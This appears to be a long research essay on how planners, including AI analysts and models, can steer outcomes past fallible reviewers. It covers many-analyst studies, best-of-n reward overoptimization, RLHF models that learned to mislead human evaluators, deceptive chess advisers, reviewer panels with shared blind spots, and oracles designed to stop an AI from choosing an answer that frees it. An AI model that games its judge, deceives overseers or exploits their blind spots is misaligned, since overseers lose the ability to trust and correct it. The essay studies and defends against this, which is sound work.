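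The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect. The full range exaggerates the disagreement, since the highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 26 of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48. Even so, someone who read only one report, picked at random, would have had a 31% chance of picking one that found no significant effect.

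The teams differed in the type of statistical model they used and in their covariates, which are the other characteristics, such as a player's position or age, that an analysis holds constant. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of covariates. Of the 406 possible pairs of teams, ten used the same set, about as many as one would expect if every team had drawn at random from 40 equally likely sets. By this rough estimate, the choice of covariates alone amounts to 5.3 bits. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that in a brain-imaging study with 70 teams, no two teams prepared the images in the same way. If all methods had been equally likely and there had been fewer than about 800 of them, the chance of this would have been less than 5%.

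Peer review explained very little of the variation in the red-card results. Before the teams knew one another's results, they rated one another's methods, and each team could then revise its own. The methods that no reviewer rated below 4 out of 7 gave a median odds ratio of 1.31, and the rest gave 1.28. Estimates from the better-rated methods didn't agree more closely, either. Their median distance from the middle estimate was 0.15, compared with 0.12 for the others. Later, two or three specialists checked each final analysis for seven possible statistical faults. Neither their fault scores nor their overall confidence correlated notably with the estimates (0.06 and −0.03), although with only 29 teams a moderate correlation could have been missed. The teams with the most statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the rest, and team leaders' initial beliefs did not predict their teams'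 results.

### A vaguer question and a wider spread

In a larger experiment, described in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Borjas and Breznau report in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* that the teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with estimated effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

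In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, and immigration could affect each differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, said that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's objection matters if the aim is to judge how reliable social science is. But a measure of residual steering should include the effect of this vagueness, because a planner with a vague task also chooses what the task means. That part of the choice is relatively easy to remove, since a reviewer who cares about pensions can ask about them specifically.

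Researchers also dispute whether better review would have removed the most extreme estimates. Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects and teams opposed to it more negative ones. Teams with strong views on either side also received lower scores from their peers, and their low-rated models helped produce the most extreme estimates. A later version appeared in *Science Advances* as *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced its numbers but traced the link with ideology to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the link was no longer statistically significant.

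Few other studies make it possible to compare how widely analysts' estimates vary. The review *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found only three many-analyst papers in the social sciences, including the red-card study, that reported every analyst's estimate in the same units. Together they covered five hypotheses.

### AI analysts and an AI auditor

The red-card project took 20 months. AI analysts can repeat such an experiment in hours, and the experimenter can change their instructions while keeping everything else the same. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three data sets: the red-card records, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long series of American election surveys. The AI analysts could clean the data and build their models as they liked, but they all had to estimate the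 same quantity, so Engzell's objection doesn't apply. Another language model, the auditor, read the complete record of each analysis, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 analyses, or 67%.

The analyses that passed review still disagreed. One question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their stated ideology more closely. The passing runs produced both positive and negative estimates.

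Bertran and colleagues also varied the analysts' instructions. Some were neutral, some said the hypothesis was probably false, and some said it was probably true. Two further versions told the analyst to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it to keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report. The share of analysts who concluded that the data supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest instructions than under the sceptical ones for the election surveys, and 66 points higher for the programming trial. Telling analysts only that the hypothesis was probably true or false made a modest difference. The choice of model also mattered, more for the red-card and programming data than for the surveys.

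The auditor noticed much of the searching. It rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest instructions and 23% under the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences between instructions but did not eliminate them. But 43% of the runs under the strongest instructions passed, so an analyst whose first attempt failed could expect to succeed within a few more. The auditor also had more evidence than a reviewer who receives only the finished report, because it could see every analysis that the analyst had tried and discarded.

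A second experiment traced much of the disagreement to a few choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and asked them to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had risen by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. This choice accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates of volume. Both measures are standard in finance, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject either. Choosing between them is 1 bit of selection, and it reverses the outcome, as did the choice between a northern and a southern hospital.

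The model an agent ran on often determined which measure it used. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet used one family of statistics, and every agent running on Claude Opus used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who knows these tendencies can influence the conclusion by picking the model, without giving it any improper instruction.

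Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports. This led 42% of the agents to change a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Next, they showed each agent the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but most of this drop seems to have come from copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among AI planners that have read one another's work is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right answer.

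### Running many analyses and submitting one

The organisers of these experiments saw every analysis, whereas a journal editor usually sees only one. Suppose a single analyst can produce analyses as varied as those of the 29 teams that analysed the football data, and runs five of them at random. There is an 84% chance that at least one will show a significant effect and at least one will not. The analyst can then choose which conclusion to submit, supported by an analysis that a competent team might have chosen in good faith.

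Producing several analyses of the same data used to take a lot of work. The human study that Gao and Xiao imitated took 343 researchers and about 27 years of labour. Their experiment cost $1,558 for 450 agent runs, or about $3.50 each, so five analyses would cost less than $20.

Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish the disagreement among their teams from p-hacking, which means choosing how to analyze data in order to reach statistical significance. Their teams knew the project would publish every analysis, and they had little to gain from a significant result. In p-hacking, each decision may be defensible on its own, but few editors would accept a paper whose authors admitted making those decisions to get the result.

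An editor needs to know how the analyst chose a significance test, because that affects how strong the evidence is. A result with a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck is weak evidence if the analyst tried twenty tests and reported the best. The council that wanted a hospital would still approve the site after learning everything about it, because the hospital is just as good whether the planner considered one site or forty. Disclosure is therefore a stronger remedy for analyses than for sites. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish the results of the alternatives and the exact instructions. A reader who sees the whole range can discount the author's favourite. Seeing all forty sites would help the council only if it then chose among them itself.

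Gao and Xiao also compared published findings with the results of alternative analyses. They took ten studies from a management journal and had one AI agent list other ways to do each analysis. A second agent removed the invalid options, and a third ran 1,755 combinations of the rest. For each study's main result, they counted the combinations that gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. The share ranged from zero to 78%, and in five of the ten studies it was 10% or less. If a tenth of the acceptable analyses support a claim, an author who wanted to make that claim and submitted one of the supporting analyses exerted 3.3 bits of selection.

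These figures don't show that the authors searched for their results. Journals tend to favour significant findings, so published papers would lean towards significance even if every author had run a single analysis. The agents also chose the significance test for each study, and in some cases it was stricter than the one the authors had used. In three of the ten studies, the agents judged the authors' own headline choice invalid. The ten studies were not a random sample of the journal, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as verdicts on the papers.

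### What one planner could reach

A spread of results between teams doesn't show that any one planner could produce them all, because a planner can only submit plans that it thinks of. An economist and a psychologist may disagree because each knows methods that the other doesn't. AI analysts can try an even narrower range of methods. In the trading study, all 150 Claude agents fitted a straight trend line, and none tried the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had used, though the wording of the task may have encouraged this.

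The spread in the 29 teams' results can also understate what a planner could do, because teams working in good faith aren't looking for extremes. The searches for partisan maps found seat counts that a random sample would almost never contain. An analyst who deliberately searches for extreme results may likewise find defensible ones outside the teams' range.

Some of the spread is error, which better review would remove. In pilot runs of the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. In Gao and Xiao's work on published studies, a reviewing agent found a mislabelled randomisation test that would have produced plausible but invalid numbers.

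It isn't always clear what counts as an error. The red-card data recorded the club and league each player belonged to when the data were collected, but he had often been playing elsewhere when he received the card. One team leader noticed that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The organisers asked the ten teams that had done this to rerun their analyses without those variables but let them decide which version to submit, and several kept at least one of the variables. If controlling for them was a mistake, the nine null results make the range of findings that would pass careful review look wider than it is.

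AI auditors don't settle such questions yet. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a single auditor, run once per paper, and acknowledges that other agents might have listed different choices and rated them differently. Fixed checklists also miss some choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside the categories set up to record them, and one of these decisions changed a conclusion. A planner could use such a choice to steer without the reviewer knowing that it existed.

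Analyses also differ from plans in what they affect. Two analyses of red cards differ in one number, which affects people only if somebody acts on it, whereas two plans to reduce waiting times could differ in which patients wait, which staff move and which other services lose money. None of these experiments measured such consequences, so they show that acceptable answers to an open-ended task can diverge, but not how much the outcomes of acceptable plans would differ.

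A detailed brief can narrow the choice. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the football teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The resulting estimates clustered around the team's own, and the decisions the team had left unstated did not change the conclusion. The test covered one method and one well-known data set. A comparable brief for the hospital would require the council to decide, before it saw any plans, which patients count, how to measure their wait and which ways of shortening it are unacceptable.

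## Choosing the best of many answers against a judge who makes mistakes

A detailed brief narrows the choice among plans that really are acceptable. It does less to rule out plans that only look acceptable, such as the hospital sites with contaminated soil. With 3 such sites among 43, a planner looking for one needs little searching to find it. A more careful reviewer makes the search longer, but a planner that can examine enough plans may still find one of the few bad ones he would approve.

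### A small error rate and a large number of plans

Let *e* be the share of bad plans among those the reviewer would approve. A plan drawn at random from the acceptable set is bad with probability *e*. Now let the planner examine *N* such plans, drawn independently, and submit a bad one if it finds any. The chance that all *N* are good is (1 − *e*)^*N*, so the planner succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

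If *e* is 0.1% and *N* is 1,000, this comes to 63%, compared with 0.1% for a plan drawn at random.

Finding something that occurs once in a thousand plans takes about 10 bits of selection. Making the reviewer ten times as accurate raises this by only 3.3 bits, because the planner can compensate by examining ten times as many plans, if it can afford them. At the $3.50 per analysis that Gao and Xiao paid for their AI agents, a thousand analyses cost $3,500 and ten thousand cost $35,000.

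The formula assumes that the planner can tell which plans the reviewer would approve and which of those are bad. If the planner could learn this only by submitting plans, some would be refused, and the refusals might make the reviewer suspicious. But a planner that understands why the reviewer makes mistakes can design a plan that exploits them, without searching through many plans.

A low *e* may also reflect well-meaning planners more than a careful reviewer. If only 0.2% of the plans people submit are bad, and the reviewer approves half of the bad ones and all of the good ones, *e* is about 0.1%. A planner that submitted only bad plans would still get half of them approved.

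### When the planner only wants a high score

Choosing the highest-scoring plan can favour a bad one even if the planner isn't designed to produce one. Many AI systems produce several answers, have a judge score them and keep the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error, so the winner tends to have a large error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the winner among 1,000 answers scores on average 4.6 standard deviations of quality above a typical answer, but only 2.3 of that is true quality and the rest is error.

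In that example, selection is still worthwhile because the winner is much better than a typical answer. Rare but large errors do more damage. For example, a judge might measure quality exactly, except that one answer in a thousand contains something that makes him give it top marks regardless of its quality.

| Answers considered | Chance that at least one fools the judge | Average quality of the winner | The same with a perfect judge |
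|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 | 3.9 |

The quality of the top-scoring answer, measured in standard deviations above an average answer, peaks at somewhere between 100 and 200 candidate answers. It then falls as more are added, until the top-scoring answer is no better than one picked at random. A planner that submits the top-scoring answer fools the judge exactly as often as a planner that deliberately looks for an answer that will fool the judge.

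### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, picks the one it scores highest. To compare this with other ways of improving a model's output, researchers measure how far each method moves the distribution of outputs, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outputs that the new procedure produces.

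For best-of-n, this average has a simple form. Give each answer a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank, while selection makes an answer of rank *u* more or less likely by a factor of *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

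Choosing the best of 1,000 answers moves the distribution by 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). The formula gives an upper bound, because the true figure may be lower if answers can tie or repeat.

Best-of-*n* can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one answer in a thousand fools the judge, the answer chosen from ten will be one of those at most 1% of the time. A small KL divergence is less reassuring, because 5.9 nats is enough to raise the chance of choosing one from 0.1% to 63%.

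Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's judgements and then optimized answers against a proxy. The gold score rose at first, but with enough optimization it peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. They called this overoptimization. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

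gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on such things as the proxy's size and training data. On this curve the score returns to its starting point at four times the divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 3 nats, which takes about 54 answers, all the benefit would be gone at 12 nats, which takes about 440,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers, needed more divergence both to gain and to lose quality.

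*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. A correction to stop models from winning with longer answers did not prevent the decline. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for reweighting the model's outputs. Before using a judge, a developer could in principle use such a law to estimate how much selection the judge can withstand. But these experiments treat one model's verdict as the truth, so they measure how well one judge imitates another, and any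 error that the gold model shares with its proxies counts as quality.

Training can also make an answer more common after the judge wrongly approves it once. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that once one deceptive output got past the monitor, training reinforced it until it dominated the agent's behaviour.

### Models trained on human approval

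Experiments with human judges are rarer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model trained for approval becomes better at its task or only more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to score highly on it.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One version used a reward model that was trained on ratings of such arguments, and another used one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. The other task was to write programs. In a pilot study, people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.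 A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

The group then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, could run the programs, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Each task had 250 questions.

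| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed at random between the two answers.

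Careless evaluation doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question both times. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

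These error rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in the earlier calculation. Even before training, if the two verdicts were independent, a planner offering two wrong programs would have had about an even chance of getting at least one past the evaluators.

### A dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that during training on the question task, the program cut off each story so early that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. When they reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question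 was.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but hid the stories again, it learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests with human evaluators. They noted that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect in that task.

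The original authors reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in widely used training software. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended is debatable.

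The criticism greatly weakens the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary training. If the judge can recognise right answers, training rewards the model for being right, and the corrected model did learn to be right. But many reviewers of plans are closer to the original reward model, because they read a justification and cannot check the facts behind it. The human evaluators had the story but not enough time to read it, and the arguments that had persuaded a judge without the story misled them too. The programming result is stronger evidence because its judge could check some things and missed others, as is usual for a reviewer.

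### Chess advisers who may be lying

Evaluating a plan properly may take years, but a chess program that plays far better than any human can score a move within seconds, so researchers can measure how bad a piece of advice was. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player an adviser much stronger than himself. A random draw decides whether the adviser tries to help him win or make him lose. The player knows the odds but not the result. In one version, he chooses a move before hearing the advice and can then keep it or switch to one the adviser suggests.

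The main thing to measure is the minimum probability that the adviser is friendly at which players should listen to it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of untrusted AI than one of 20%. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile adviser to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, because an obvious blunder would expose it. A friendly adviser's best moves may also look strange enough to arouse suspicion.

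In chess, several moves may lead to positions that perfect players would draw, but some of these positions are easy for people to play and others are full of traps. An adviser who knows which are which can influence who wins while suggesting only moves that a perfect engine would rate as equal. People's mistakes are also partly predictable. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes models that learned from 182 million blunders in online games to predict whether a human would make one in a given position. A planner with such a model of its reviewer can directly select plans that the reviewer is likely to misjudge.

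In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong program chose one move per game for a weaker one. Without help, the weaker program averaged 0.51 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. One chosen move raised that average to between 0.66 and 0.71, depending on how the strong program decided when to intervene, and two moves raised it to 0.82. The strong program was trying to help, but a hostile adviser could presumably also choose when to give bad advice, so the share of its advice that is bad would be a poor measure of the damage.

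In 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong tried the idea on a small scale. In their game, described in *Deception Chess*, a player with one honest adviser and two who wanted him to lose played against a computer. He won, but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to gain his trust and ran out of time to betray him. The liar also invented a warning that the player's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be true and saved the player from a serious mistake. The organiser arranged only one more game. In that game, a beginner who was short of time followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion over the honest adviser's protests and lost.

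In *AI debate*, also from 2023, readers could question two imitation AIs about a chess position. One reader questioned them at length and decided with 75% confidence to trust the dishonest one. A chess engine scored the position after its move at −2, compared with +2 for the honest one's move. Two moves the reader had considered himself would have scored 0, so he would have done better to ignore both AIs. The games varied in skill gaps and time limits, and there were too few to establish a rate, but in each one someone with access to honest advice had trouble recognising it.

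AI players have since made larger tests possible. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four AI agents discuss and vote on each move. The agents played 20 games in each setting, and a chess engine scored the final positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

| Team | Median final score |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
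| Three honest agents and a weak but honest one | +91 |
| Three honest agents and a dishonest one | −284.5 |
| The same, with a warning that one might be dishonest | +145 |
| Four honest agents with the same warning | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and a dishonest one, with an outside detector that removes suspects | +262 |

The weak agent and the dishonest one both gave bad advice, but the dishonest one did far more damage because it chose which bad moves to argue for and how. Researchers had refined its strategy over many rounds of automated search. Warning the agents helped when one was dishonest but hurt when all were honest, because they began to accuse one another. The warned team even scored higher with a dishonest member than without one, which suggests that smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

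### More reviewers and the errors they share

The obvious remedy is to find better reviewers, or more of them. A better reviewer lowers *e* but has to keep up with the planner. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites an estimate that oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system under review is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. Elo is the rating scale used in chess, where a player with that advantage would expect to score about 91% of the points.

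Adding reviewers looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether their errors are independent. If each reviewer approves 1% of bad plans and their errors are independent, three reviewers will all approve only one bad plan in a million. If one bad plan in a thousand has a flaw that none of them can see, all three will approve about one in a thousand. In the table, a single reviewer approves 1% of bad plans in both cases, and a plan needs every reviewer's approval.

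| Reviewers | Bad plans tried per success, independent errors | Bad plans tried per success, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 925 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second reviewer helps, but adding more makes little difference. A planner that knows about the blind spot needs only one try to exploit it.

The programming study by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much real reviewers' errors overlap. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. If the verdicts had been correlated only because both tracked the truth, their correlation would have been about 0.49², or 0.24. The excess implies that the evaluators' errors had a correlation of about 0.5. When errors overlap this much, averaging any number of verdicts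 removes at most about half of the error variance, so averaging a thousand such verdicts reduces it about as much as averaging two with independent errors.

AI reviewers' mistakes may overlap just as much, especially if the reviewers run on the same model. In the chess experiment, Le Mercier and colleagues found that a judge running on the same model as the agents missed 61% of the dishonest ones. A second judge of that kind would probably miss many of the same agents.

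Requiring unanimity also means refusing more good plans. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of good plans, three reviewers together refuse 27% and ten refuse 65%. Alternatively, a single reviewer can demand a higher score when he knows that the planner has been selecting, as some rules for approving mergers do.

Before relying on a panel, its organiser should measure how often all its members approve the same bad plan, because multiplying their separate error rates assumes those errors are independent. The test plans should include some from a person or program that searches for mistakes the reviewers make, since ordinary bad plans may not expose the mistakes they share. If their errors overlap, adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another reviewer of the same kind. For example, ten programmers who each run two or three simple tests may all approve a faulty program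 that one programmer running all 34 tests would reject.

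## An oracle limited to a short list of answers

Adding reviewers still leaves the planner free to write any plan. Another approach is to have people write and check a short list of options, from which the planner only picks one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They called the design a low-bandwidth oracle because each answer conveys very little information.

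### Taking the dangerous answer off the list

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and gets its highest possible reward if it escapes from confinement. They also assume that at least one answer, *e*, would eventually lead people to release it, whether through trickery, bribery or some subtle effect on events. The oracle starts just after someone has asked a question and chooses one output from *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ and *e*. Every output except *e* ends the episode with the oracle still confined, so an intelligent oracle chooses *e*, however good the other answers are.

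The low-bandwidth design replaces these outputs with a list *L* = {*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₘ} that doesn't contain *e*. The oracle would still choose *e* if it could, but it can't output it. This protection works even if the oracle has bad motives and reviewers miss its tricks, as long as the people who compile *L* leave out every answer that could lead to an escape.

People who limit an oracle to a short list of answers can check the entries one by one, or they can estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. A length limit saves work but has to be very tight. Twenty characters, using only letters and spaces, can form 27²⁰ different messages (about 95 bits), far more than anyone could read.

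Checking each answer individually works best when the list is short. Suppose each answer that passes the check still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. A yes-or-no list then has a 0.2% chance of containing a dangerous answer, and a list of 32 has about a 3% chance. The risk grows with the number of options, as it did for a planner searching for a reviewer's mistakes, but here the people who write the list decide how many options the planner has.

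### Scoring an answer

The list supplies only part of the question. The rest comes from the rule that determines the oracle's reward. If *L* is a list of companies and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(*o*) = (|*L*| − r(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and r(*o*) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

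This rule favours the company with the best average rank, which may not be the one most likely to come first. Suppose one of 1,000 companies is certain to come 300th, while another has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last. The steady company scores 0.70 and the risky one scores 0.40 on average, so the oracle prefers the steady one, even though it can't be the right answer when people ask which company will come first.

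Ranking is harder when the options are research projects, because nobody can fund them all to see which succeeds. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding the oracle's pick and a second project drawn at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better judges rate its pick. The judges' assessment can be entirely subjective. The second project needs funding too, since otherwise the oracle would get credit for the effect of the funding.

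Armstrong (2019) gives a simpler version in *Contest*, a competition for questions to put to such oracles. The oracle picks one of a million AI safety projects, which is funded along with another chosen at random. The oracle earns its reward if, after a year, the judges think its project did better than the random one. A project of rank *r* would beat |*L*| − *r* of the |*L*| − 1 others, so its chance of beating a random one is R(*o*). Funding two projects therefore gives the oracle the same average reward as funding and ranking all million.

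### What the limit covers

An answer from the list *L* carries at most log₂|*L*| bits, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 5 bits for 32 answers and 19.9 bits for a million. The oracle can exert at most this much selection over the list.

One of Armstrong's sample questions is which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. People had warned him that the AI might shape his idea of what "surprise" means. He replied that the AI had only "three bits or so" of optimisation power, because he didn't have many friends, and that he would therefore be doing most of the thinking himself.

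The reply is reasonable for a question about friends, where little depends on the answer, but a single bit can decide a great deal, as the choice between a northern and a southern hospital showed. Whatever the oracle is after, though, the list limits the damage to what would follow from its worst answer. How reassuring this limit is depends on what people do with the answer. Reading the name of a company that runs prisons is harmless, but giving that company the contract affects thousands of prisoners. Armstrong and O'Rourke's test for a safe answer is whether it could free the oracle, and a list can pass this test even if its entries lead to very different outcomes.

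In a contest entry by Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, people list possible actions, ask the oracle which would have the best consequences, carry out its choice, and have judges score the result. A commenter, cousin_it, imagined that a hostile AI was about to emerge and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI, once in power, could give it the maximum reward. The oracle's choice would decide whether the hostile AI took over, even if every action on the list looked sensible.

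### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know whether it is right, so the answer can change the outcome. If the oracle names a company and investors believe it, they buy the shares and the price goes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer, or questions that are at least "top answer preserving". To define this, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list. A question is top answer preserving if

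arg max E(R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = arg max E(R(*o*′))

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it. The condition allows the prediction to affect the outcome, as long as it doesn't change which answer is best.

For example, suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle gave no answer, and naming a company makes its own shares rise further. The last three columns show where each company would rank if the oracle named it.

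| Company | Rise if the oracle is silent | Naming adds 0.5 points | Naming adds 2 points | Naming adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| B | 4% | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| C | 1% | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

With a boost of half a point, only A earns the full reward, so the question is top answer preserving. With a boost of two points, the oracle can name A or B and be right either way. With five points, it can name any of the three. In the last two cases, more than one answer earns the full reward, so anything else that influences the oracle's choice can decide which shareholders get richer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider these the worst questions to ask, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

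Announcing a prediction can also make it false. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers how likely this is for an oracle that the whole market recognises. In the example above, if naming A reduced its gain by two percentage points, A would rise by 3% and finish behind B.

Acting quietly on the answer helps with both problems. In another of Armstrong's sample questions, the oracle picks one of a thousand companies and the programmer invests in it discreetly. Earthquakes are safer still, because no prediction can cause or prevent one. An entry in *Contest* asks the oracle whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area within a given time. "No" earns nothing, a wrong "yes" costs 1, and a correct "yes" earns 1/*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability at which people would want a warning. If the oracle thinks the probability is *q*, it expects "yes" to earn

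*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. For a warning threshold of 5%, a correct "yes" earns 19. The oracle has no influence over the earthquake, but a false alarm could still empty a city.

### Two safe answers that are dangerous together

Someone who trusts only very short messages may want to join several of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits, when people are confident that a message is safe only up to 5 bits. If one oracle gives the first 5 bits and another gives the last 5, each chooses from 32 safe answers, but the reader sees one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs, which nobody has checked. Four oracles would produce over a million possible combinations.

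Medicines have the same problem. Thirty-two drugs may each be safe alone, yet some pairs of them may be dangerous, and checking each drug separately doesn't reveal which pairs.

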